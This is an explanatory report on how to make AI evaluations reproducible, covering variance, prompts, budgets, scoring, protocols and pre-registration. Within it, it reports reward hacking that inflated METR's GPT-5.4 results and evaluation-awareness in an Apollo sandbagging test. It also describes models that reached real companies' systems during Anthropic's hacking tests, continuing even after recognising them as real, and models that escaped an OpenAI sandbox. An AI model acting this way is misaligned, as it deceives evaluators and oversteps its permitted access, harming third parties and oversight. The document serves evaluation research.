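Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the likeliest word. If its chance of being right would otherwise range evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions, at temperature zero it always gets the questions above 50% right and the others wrong. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, which repeated runs can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score or alter the behaviour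 that the tester wanted to measure. In the joint exercise, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one of the two models' Intercode score by about 39% and hardly affected the other's.

### Prompts and answer formats

A test's answer format can determine whether a new model looks more dangerous than the last one. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, models have to find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's safety report for its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, which requires identifying all of the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and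 could no longer distinguish the two models.

SecureBio published the recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference in results. But readers would have concluded from OpenAI's figures that virology skills had not improved at all, although the later figures showed a clear improvement.

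Differences in test format can also make it harder to compare models with people. Google's report for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's score on an early version of the virology test but no human score. Reed and colleagues added an expert score to Google's chart, but warned readers that the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

Prompts had a large effect in the 2024 pilot. The three institutes tested Llama on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, and deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the British team's prompt, which gave basic instructions without examples. It scored 77.5 with the Singaporean team's prompt, which added four examples. It scored 82.7 with the American team's prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and included detailed instructions that the team had spent extra time tailoring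 to this test. These differences came from the prompts and not from a bug, as the GSM8K gap did. The institutes concluded that reporting the spread of scores across prompts described the model more fully than reporting any single score.

*SafetyRepro* (2026) tested whether settings that researchers commonly leave unspecified could reverse a comparison between models. It varied these settings for three small open models on several tests of truthfulness, bias and similar properties. On every test, some choice of settings changed which of two models looked better. It also ran one model through three popular evaluation packages with the same nominal settings, and found that the packages did not score the same thing. One, for example, scored the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed list of answers. Small models may be more sensitive to these settings than the largest ones, and *SafetyRepro*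 doesn't claim that its results apply more widely.

Changes to the prompt don't always affect scores much. In the joint hacking exercise, the institutes tried two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. One model's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and the other's from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from the prompt. A difference of five or six points would still matter if the pass mark were 65%. Ten attempts at 79 tasks may also have been too few to distinguish a real effect of that size from chance. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are still wide.

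### Harness and computing budget

Models now work on some tests for hours, and how far they get can depend on how much computing the tester allows. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these ranges by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. Even the 100-million-token result is therefore only a lower bound on what the models could do.

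The joint exercise appears to contradict this. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and the benefit of more tokens had begun to level off before 1 million. The larger limit did not help one of the models because it was mostly repeating plans that had already failed, even though it had used up its entire allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench.

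The difference is most likely because the models in the joint exercise weren't capable enough to make use of more time. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may gain more from a larger budget. If so, a limit that was high enough for one generation of models could hide the abilities of the next, even though the test hadn't changed. Testers have to try a higher limit to find out, because they can't infer this from how often a model hits the current one.

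The harness can also affect results. During long tasks, a model eventually runs out of room for the record of what it has done. Some harnesses use compaction, which preserves the important parts of that record as the task goes on. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction than without it on the company's own cyber ranges.

OpenAI also cites CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, on which switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed both measured performance and cost. Using the same harness for all models makes them easier to compare, but the results can understate what a model can do if the harness lacks features that help with the task.

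A model can sometimes make up for a poor harness by using more tokens. In the joint exercise, the institutes removed the tool that let the models run Python programs. Success rates fell only slightly, since the models could often run Python through the command line instead. But on Intercode, one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. If the testers had also set a tight token limit, removing the tool would probably have lowered the scores much more. Testers can't detect such combined effects by varying one setting at a time, as the exercise did.

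### Scoring

Two testers can also reach different results from the same model behavior if they score it differently. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those runs as successes.

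The 13-hour figure counts some runs in which the model succeeded at something other than the intended task. The other figure, which treats every shortcut as a failure, could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. For a rule-out claim, a cautious reader would want both figures and an account of which runs the reviewers disqualified.

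Faults in the test can also lower a score, making a model look safer than it is. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it all ten times. Seah and colleagues searched the records for keywords that suggested such faults and found them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A keyword search is crude, and a better model could often have worked around the faults.

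Scoring is harder still when a test measures behaviour rather than skill. Another part of the joint exercise examined whether AI agents would help with fraud or leak private information. The institutes had two language models mark the agents' behaviour and compared the marks with human judgements. In French, the human marker disagreed with one model on 10% of the fraud cases and with the other on 14%. For leaks of private information, the figures were 20% and 34%. Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge, such as whether an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name has leaked it or just done its job. The organisers also had to rewrite their marking instructions, which at first listed only ways to fail, because agents that had behaved well were being marked as failures.

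The Canadian team found a different problem in the Farsi results. Some tasks contained a hidden instruction, such as an order to send someone's data to a stranger, and an agent passed if it did not follow the instruction. Both models did better on these tasks in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the models were simply worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, since their tools also failed more often in that language. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

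### Repeating a test

A result can be reproducible in three senses. It may hold when someone reruns the same test code on the same model, when another team independently carries out the test from a description, or when someone writes new test items of the same kind.

Rerunning the same code shows how much of a result was due to chance, but it can't show that the code is correct, because the misnamed file in Intercode would be misnamed in every run. Another team is more likely to notice such mistakes, as the Singapore institute's revised score shows. Testing on new items shows whether the conclusion holds beyond the original questions, which is usually what matters for a rule-out claim.

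Even a simple rerun is often impossible, because most of the leading models run only on their developers' servers, and a developer can update a model without changing its name. The version a company tested before release may also have been an early one, or one with its safeguards switched off, that nobody outside the company will ever use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 paper, recommends that testers record more than a model's name, including when and how they accessed it, its numerical precision, the random seeds, the exact prompts and the version of any model used for grading. It also recommends a checksum of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes if the weights do, though only the developer can provide one for a private model.

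Some variation remains even when the model is the same. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several sources of variation besides the model's word choices, including time limits, slow connections and the rules for retrying failed requests. Evaluators should therefore expect reruns to agree within a margin of error rather than exactly.

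The code needed to repeat a test may also be missing. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 24 AI benchmarks in *BetterBench* (2024) and found that 17 did not come with easy-to-run scripts for replicating the results. A team that wants to repeat such a test has to write its own version, and the GSM8K example shows how easily two versions can differ.

Repeating a test independently also takes money, equipment and access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the International Network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote new tasks and tools for the third exercise and annotated results in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They conclude only that contributing to an evaluation is different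 from being able to carry one out, not that Kenya couldn't have repeated the test.

The third exercise was the largest, but it provides less evidence than the pilot about differences between teams. In the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on a common setup and then divided the variations among themselves. For most of the fraud and privacy tests, Singapore ran the models and the others analysed the results, although France and South Korea also ran some variations. This was an efficient way to study the effect of each setting, but a poor way to find out whether nine teams starting from the same description would arrive at the same score. In the pilot, three teams did examine that question using a freely available model, and they needed weekly meetings and shared code to bring their scores together.

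New test questions on dangerous subjects raise a different problem. A public set of questions about making a pathogen might help someone make one, and could end up in the training data of later models. If the developer keeps the questions secret, other teams can't check them or write comparable ones. Questions that need specialist knowledge are also slow and expensive to write.

Results can be reproduced well when the subject is harmless. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 24 entries on a public set of tasks and again on a held-back set. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and the rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean the same order). Individual results were less stable, with only 80% of single tests giving the same verdict in all three runs. The same people wrote both sets of tasks, so the results were easier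 to reproduce than they would be on tasks written by strangers.

An outside body could hold the secret items and run the tests. In July 2026, NIST started a programme in which developers submit models to be tested on data they can't see, with common measures and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can also contribute their own data and receive results for leading models. An outside body can repeat a test this way without publishing it, but everyone else has to trust that the items are sound. The programme would also help only with models that NIST can access.

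*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* finds that ordinary machine learning results are the easiest to reproduce, and that reproducibility falls as claims become more consequential. It finds the largest gaps in disclosure around claims that a model is safe enough. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, since a test of bomb-making knowledge can't be as open as a test of school maths. But the need to keep questions secret doesn't explain why a developer would leave out the number of runs, the token limit or the marking rules.

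### Changing a test without losing the comparison

METR has faced many of these problems in its time-horizon measurements because models kept becoming too capable for its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. At the same time, it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a free package from the UK AI Security Institute.

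Any of these changes could have shifted the scores. If METR had used the new version only for new models, nobody could have told whether a longer time horizon came from a better model or a different test. METR therefore re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new tasks and software. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the earlier results did not depend heavily on the particular tasks or software used. The overall trend was more sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still includes the old series alongside the new one and links to the analysis code and raw data.

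In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time each task takes a human, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The fit included regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme curves, which METR had applied wrongly. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. METR could apply the same correction to every model because it had analysed them all in the same way.

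METR also found that its results become more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of its tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve should fall, so the estimate depends more on the assumptions behind the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. METR will need longer tasks to measure stronger models. It will also have to run older models on those tasks to keep the series comparable, which it can do only while developers keep those models available.

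## What does a written evaluation protocol specify?

Before a test, a written evaluation protocol specifies choices such as the limits on the model's reasoning, in enough detail for another team to follow. The institutes that tested Llama in 2024 had to compare code and transcripts to discover that they had set different limits.

Testers can consult several guides when writing a protocol. METR's example protocol covers the whole process with METR's own tasks, elicitation rules and scoring methods, although METR called it a "beta" and numbered it 0.1. In its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST requested comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST appears not to have issued a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI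 Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its own guidance, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

NIST's draft, like the Network's guidance, deals only with automated tests. For uplift studies, NIST asked for comments on a separate draft in November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

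### What must stay fixed for which claim

A protocol starts with the claim the test should support, because the claim determines which conditions the tester must keep constant. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes claims about how models compare, the most a model can do, and how well safeguards hold.

OpenAI recommends comparing two models on the same tasks, with the same scoring and budget. The models can share one harness, or the tester can choose a small set of standard harnesses in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example. METR uses the same tasks, scoring, curve-fitting method and handful of harnesses for all the models in a batch, so a reader can attribute a difference in scores to the models.

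OpenAI recommends that testers measure the most a model can do by using the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs this kind of setup. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the tester can use, the tester should report it as a lower bound.

Suppose two models score 44 and 24 on the same 100 questions with the same simple harness. This is good evidence that the first model is better under those conditions. If a harness built for the first model then raises its score to 58, the original comparison is still valid, but evaluators can't use the 44 to rule out a capability whose threshold is a score of 50. They also can't fairly compare the 58 with the 24, because nobody put as much effort into raising the second model's score.

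Tests of safeguards should use testers whose capabilities match those of the attacker in question. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built their own harness to apply it. Testers who had tried only simple prompts could have claimed only that the safeguards resist such prompts. OpenAI also warns that testers with far more resources than the attacker would exaggerate the danger.

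OpenAI has a stake in these rules. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding tool, saying that its users are likely to use it. But strong elicitation tends to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, so the company's advice on capability claims isn't self-serving. The playbook doesn't settle how to test a model's tendencies, such as deceiving users. In those tests, a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves.

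OpenAI's advice is compatible with the Network's rule that marking stays the same while prompting depends on the purpose. But a marking scheme for open-ended answers often needs changes after testers see some answers. They can make those changes using practice items, then freeze the scheme and use it to mark every model's answers.

### The construct and the items

A protocol next specifies the construct, the specific ability that the test should measure. The Network advises testers to define it precisely and in advance, to state what it excludes, and to measure its components separately.

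Suppose a railway company wants to know whether a chatbot can plan journeys from printed timetables. The chatbot has to read a table, add up times and notice that a train doesn't run on Sundays. A chatbot that fails because it misreads the layout might plan well from a timetable in another format, so a low score wouldn't prove that it can't plan journeys. The company should also state that it isn't testing whether the chatbot is polite or can sell tickets.

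The tester then has to justify the link between the test items and what they are meant to measure. The Network separates benchmarks that measure an ability directly from those that measure something related to it or that predict a real outcome. Anthropic's code speed-up task, for example, is related to the ability to replace a research staff but doesn't measure that ability directly.

Automatic scoring can unintentionally narrow a test. The Network warns that testers who choose it tend to drift towards what software can mark. For example, the railway company could easily score arrival times, which have one right answer, and never check whether a sensible passenger would accept a three-hour wait at midnight.

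The Network wants testers to read the items where possible, and to check that they are neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models. A human score also helps, since without one it may be unclear whether 10% is a good or poor result. Testers also need to know whether the model's training data included the items. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language account of the NIST draft, mentions canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that testers put in a set of questions. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the questions.

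Keeping the questions private is another defence. Scale AI, which produces training data and tests, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with NIST. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive said it was key that models had never seen the material.

### Tuning on some items and reporting on others

Elicitation is largely trial and error. The tester changes a prompt, looks at the answers and changes it again, which is hard to reconcile with fixing a test in advance. The Network addresses this by letting testers experiment freely on some of the items and hiding the rest from them.

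It suggests dividing the items into three sets with no overlap. Testers use an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items to see how the model behaves. They try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the held-out set. Testers don't look at this set until they have chosen the final settings, and they calculate the reported score from it alone.

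The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on the same 100 items and reports the best score. With a within-item variance of 0.10, that score will on average be about five points too high by luck. For a rule-out claim, this error is cautious because it makes the model look more capable than it is. The mistake is more worrying when a developer tunes safeguards, because a filter adjusted until it blocks all 100 test requests may still let new ones through.

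Holding items back makes the result less precise. For a model that gets about half of the items right, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items. With all 100 items it is 5 points, but with a held-out set of 25 it is 10. A model that solves 11 of the 25 has a score of 44%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 64%.

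Using fewer test items makes a rule-out claim much weaker. In the earlier example of a dangerous model and a safe one, cutting the test from 100 items to 25 raises the chance of clearing the dangerous model from 13% to 31% and lowers the likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" from 7.2 to 2.8.

Repeating the 25 items would not help much, because a between-item variance of 0.15 leaves a standard error of 7.7 points even with unlimited runs. A stricter pass mark helps more. If the developer clears only models with ten or fewer correct answers out of 25, the dangerous model is cleared about 10% of the time, but the safe model fails 41% of its tests.

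The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. A tester with 400 items can hold out a quarter of them and still have a standard error of 5 points. A tester with only 100 could explore on 5, tune on 20 and hold out 75, for a standard error of 5.8 points. But 20 items may be too few to tell a good prompt from a mediocre one, and a mediocre prompt can distort the result more than sampling error does. Where the subject allows it, writing extra items for tuning is better than either split.

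The protocol should also require testers to log their tuning. For each iteration, the Network wants them to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, including the settings they abandoned. A reader can then see how many prompts the testers tried and whether they tuned one model more than another.

Complete transcripts can reveal things that scores don't. The Princeton University researchers who commented on NIST's draft checked transcripts of AI agents doing simulated customer service against a list of rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which they could not have learned from the accuracy scores alone.

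### Settings, safeguards and budget

Inference settings control how a model produces its answers. They include the temperature and the reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it answers. The Network also includes the provider, because companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can take in at once, or store its numbers less precisely to save computing power. Either change can noticeably weaken the model. Testers can look for this by checking whether results on the exploratory items roughly match published ones.

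The protocol must also specify whether the safeguards are on or off, because refusals can distort a measurement of the model's capabilities. If a model answers 44 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 15, it scores 44% overall, below a 50% pass mark, but 52% on the questions it attempted. Neither figure is clearly right, since the refused questions may have been harder. The tester can repeat those questions with the safeguards off or, to rule out a capability cautiously, count every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many items refusals affected.

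A budget can limit tokens, time, money, steps and attempts. DCOD gives the example of capping an agent at 500,000 weighted tokens so that one system can't beat another simply by using more computing power. This is a good reason to set a cap when comparing systems, but a cap chosen for that purpose may be far too low for a rule-out claim. On the UK institute's simulated networks, models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

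OpenAI suggests that testers report the expected cost of a success when they can measure it. If each attempt costs $20 and 5% of attempts succeed, an attacker who can keep trying will need 20 attempts on average, at a cost of $400. Whether that is reassuring depends on the attacker's budget, so the 5% success rate alone isn't enough to judge the risk.

According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They run each task five times and want repetition to be a basic requirement, along with tests of whether the agent can handle reworded instructions, rearranged data and faults in its tools. This could multiply costs for a small evaluator, and the Network acknowledges that what testers with little money should do first is still an open question.

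### Scoring, analysis and stopping

Scoring rules should cover how to combine repeated attempts. If a model solves an item on two attempts out of five, the item counts as 0.4 if the tester takes the average, 1 if any success is enough, and 0 if a majority of attempts must succeed. The average suits a claim about typical performance, but a single success may matter more if an attacker can try again. The Network wants testers to choose a rule that fits what the evaluation is meant to measure and to state that rule.

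When a language model grades the responses, the Network recommends comparing its grades with human ones on a representative sample. The protocol can specify the size of that sample and what to do if the grades disagree. It can also specify in advance how to handle faulty items and reward hacking of the kind METR found in GPT-5.4's results.

Some checks require the tester to examine the model's reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove a skill or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it showed little sign of deliberately underperforming. But its recorded reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in control versions of the task. The scores are reassuring, but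 this recognition makes it harder to be sure that the model would behave the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

The analysis plan specifies how the tester will calculate the margin of error and what result would support the claim. A cautious plan also includes a safety margin for later progress, since users may find better tools and prompts after the release. METR's resources include research on how large this safety margin should be.

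A stopping rule fixes the number of runs, so that the tester can't keep running the test until the score looks right. Debugging makes such a rule harder to apply. The Network advises testers to alternate between small and larger trial runs until they are confident that the test works, and only then to start the full run. This is sensible, but it leaves the tester to decide when the test works, and the tester may be quicker to suspect a bug when the score is unwelcome. Debugging only on exploratory and tuning items removes most of the temptation to act on that bias. Depositing a time-stamped copy of the plan would let outsiders check that the rules came before the result.

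### The environment and its limits

A written protocol should specify the test's environment, which used to seem like a technical matter that hardly needed including. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests.

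In the tests, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. When models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

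The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed them days after OpenAI announced that its own models had hacked another company. That announcement had prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, six of which contained the three incidents. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of those six. Occasional spot checks afterwards are therefore a poor substitute for testing the connection beforehand.

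Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped includes checking every route to the internet before the test and monitoring the logs during it. Anthropic also thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in and out of scope. A protocol could have covered all of this in a few lines and named the person responsible for each check. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about the setup, so writing it down for both to approve might have exposed the mistake.

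The six runs were also unsound as measurements, because a model that attacks a real company instead of the simulated one is no longer doing the task the testers designed, and its success or failure can't be scored in the same way.

A written scope might not have restrained every model. In four of the six runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, carried on even after recognising that the system was real. A newer research model stopped when it realised this, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has a commercial interest in that interpretation because it sells the models.

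OpenAI's case shows another limit of written rules. Its testers had isolated the environment, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Testers therefore need to plan for possible containment failure by deciding in advance who will watch the runs and when to stop them.

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since published voluntary general advice on this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices include defining each AI agent's boundaries and permitted actions, limiting its network access to an approved list, and confirming that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should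 assess the risks before an evaluation begins and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, and a model tested without it may perform worse than it would when they use it. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the danger of looser containment. A protocol can at least state what the model had access to, so that readers know which conditions the score applies to.

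### A protocol for 100 railway problems

The railway company's protocol could fit on half a page. Suppose the company wants to rule out that the chatbot can plan most journeys, because if it can, the company would have to retrain its information staff.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot solves fewer than half of one-day journey problems, even with a skilled user's prompts. |
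| Construct | Finding the earliest possible arrival from printed timetables. Excludes fares, bookings and conversation. |
| Items | 100 new, unpublished problems. Two clerks check every answer, and two others solve 30 problems each for a human score. |
| Split | 5 exploratory, 20 tuning and 75 held-out, drawn at random. |
| Elicitation | Up to 15 prompts in two working days. Log every change. Use the prompt with the best tuning score. |
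| Inference settings | One named model version on its developer's servers, default temperature, highest reasoning effort. |
| Safeguards | Off. Report any refusals and count them as correct. |
| Budget | 20,000 tokens and a calculator for each attempt, three attempts per item. First try double the tokens on the tuning items, and raise the limit if scores improve. |
| Scoring | Software compares the arrival time with the answer key and averages the three attempts. A clerk checks 30 marks. |
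| Analysis | Average score with a 95% interval that allows for the choice of items. The claim stands if the whole interval is below 50%. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 225 attempts, whatever the score. Repeat an attempt only if the software crashes. |
| Environment | No internet access. A second person confirms this before the first run. The prompt lists the files the model may use. Somebody monitors the runs and halts them if the model reaches anything else. |

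With a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10, the standard error is about 4.9 points, so the chatbot has to score about 40% or less for the test to support the claim. If its true success rate is 40%, this will happen only about half of the time, even though the claim is true. The company could reduce that risk by adding problems to the test, or accept it because judging a capable chatbot incapable would be a worse error.

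Several entries would change if the company were testing a different claim. To compare two chatbots, it would use the same prompt and token limit for both and wouldn't need a pass mark. To find out whether passengers could get the chatbot to reveal staff rosters, it would turn the safeguards on and replace the timetable problems with attempts to extract the rosters. It would also have to decide how much time and skill to assume those passengers have.

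### Assessments made to measure

NIST has also proposed a more flexible approach in a draft called NIST AI 200-2, which it opened for two months of comment in August 2026. It introduced the draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST argues that people use AI for such different purposes that each organisation needs measurements suited to its own goals.

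The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment, which it calls a "TEVV-Athlon". Each TEVV-Athlon applies a series of "Events" and "Tools" to an AI system to produce data about the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Organisations that follow the framework would share a design method, but not necessarily tasks, settings or pass marks.

A railway company and a hospital could each write a protocol for assessing the same chatbot and fix it in advance. Their scores would be hard to compare, but that is no problem if each only wants to know whether the chatbot suits its own work. It would be a problem for a government trying to work out which of two developers has the more dangerous model if each developer had designed its own test. The government would need at least some tasks in common, with the same scoring and budget. But if those shared tasks missed a threat that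 only one of the models poses, a customised test would be more likely to find it.

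## How can an evaluator show that the plan came before the result?

The railway company's protocol sets a pass mark of 50% and a limit of 225 attempts. An outsider can't tell from the document whether the company chose those numbers before or after it tested the chatbot. The date at the top doesn't prove this, since anyone can type any date. To convince outsiders, the company has to prove that the document existed on a certain day, which is easy, and that nobody had run the test by then, which is much harder.

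Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics pre-register their plans to show that they wrote them before they had results. They deposit the plan in a repository such as the Open Science Framework, and can keep it hidden until they are ready to publish. Their paper links to the plan, so readers can see which analyses the researchers had planned and which they thought of later.

### From the goal to the final report

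Carro and colleagues adapted this practice to AI in PREP-Eval, which divides an evaluation into six phases. They borrowed its structure from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects.

1. The evaluators state why they are testing, separately from what they will measure. The railway company wants to know whether to retrain its information staff, and it will measure the share of journey problems the chatbot solves.
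2. They choose their methods, justify the choice and specify how they will analyse the data.
3. They draw up a timetable and a list of resources, circulate the draft for comments, and deposit the final version in a time-stamped repository (step 3.2).
4. They try out the setup on a small scale, then run the full test.
5. They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how far the result depends on its assumptions.
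6. They draw conclusions and file a final report next to the original plan, explaining any departures from it (step 6.4).

The plan isn't binding. Evaluators can return to an earlier phase, change the setup after a pilot, and adjust the analysis once they have explored the data. Adjusting the analysis this late allows the data-dependent choices that worried Gelman and Loken, but the deposited plan makes them visible. If the railway company discards six ambiguous problems after seeing the score, it has to say so in the final report, and a reader can ask what the score was with the six included.

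A common complaint about pre-registration is that it adds too much work at the start and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early avoids expensive surprises later, and that evaluators may explore as much as they like if they say which decisions they made in advance. They concede that PREP-Eval can be counterproductive when time is very short, the work is purely exploratory, or a routine test already has settled methods. Time is often very short before a release, as it was for SecureBio with OpenAI's Astra.

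PREP-Eval also lacks a track record. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on six examples. They filled in the protocol for five existing studies from the published papers, and the sixth example is hypothetical. The examples show that the protocol fits many kinds of evaluation, but not that using it changes what evaluators find.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plans its evaluations before it has the model because time is short. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says that approving the experiments and a draft report at this stage "amounts to 'preregistration'". The documents cover the risk models, tasks, human baselines, scoring, analysis and the headline statements AISI expects to make. They include guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts and settings, which staff can choose only after trying them on the model.

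AISI's stated reasons are to reduce the work left for the testing period, to give its research directors and outside advisers time to check quality, and to make sure everyone agrees on what the report will look like. It doesn't list convincing outsiders as a reason or mention depositing the plans anywhere public. Early approval may well keep its own testers disciplined, but readers have to trust AISI that the plan came before the results.

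An outside evaluator could fairly easily prove that its plan came before the result. The developer knows what day it gave the evaluator access, so a plan time-stamped before that day must have come before the test. A developer that tests its own model has no such date, because it has had access to the model throughout.

### Sealing a plan without publishing it

A developer may have good reasons to keep a plan secret. A plan for a biological test could reveal dangerous questions, and attackers could use a plan for testing safeguards to learn what the developer is worried about. Carro and colleagues therefore allow evaluators to share the plan only with a secure third party or a review board. The third party keeps a copy and can later confirm when the plan arrived and whether the report matches it. Readers then have to trust the third party, and the developer has to trust it not to leak the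 plan.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, requires less trust. A standard program such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint or to recover the contents from it. The developer publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date that the developer can't alter later. When the developer shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the published one.

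If outsiders could guess everything in a short plan except the pass mark, they could compute the fingerprint for every mark from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. The developer also has to keep the exact file, because opening and saving it again in a word processor may change the fingerprint.

### Registering too late or too often

A time stamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but the developer may already have run the test. Carro and colleagues call registering a plan after testing "post-registration". Their main defence is to let reviewers request changes to the plan. If a reviewer wants three attempts per item instead of one, or twice the token budget, a team that has secretly finished testing can no longer use its results as they stand. Reviewers must be able to read the plan, so this defence works with a confidential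 deposit with a knowledgeable third party but not with a published fingerprint alone.

An outside body could also withhold the test items until it receives the developer's plan. The developer could still have practised on similar items, but it couldn't have known its score on these when it wrote the plan.

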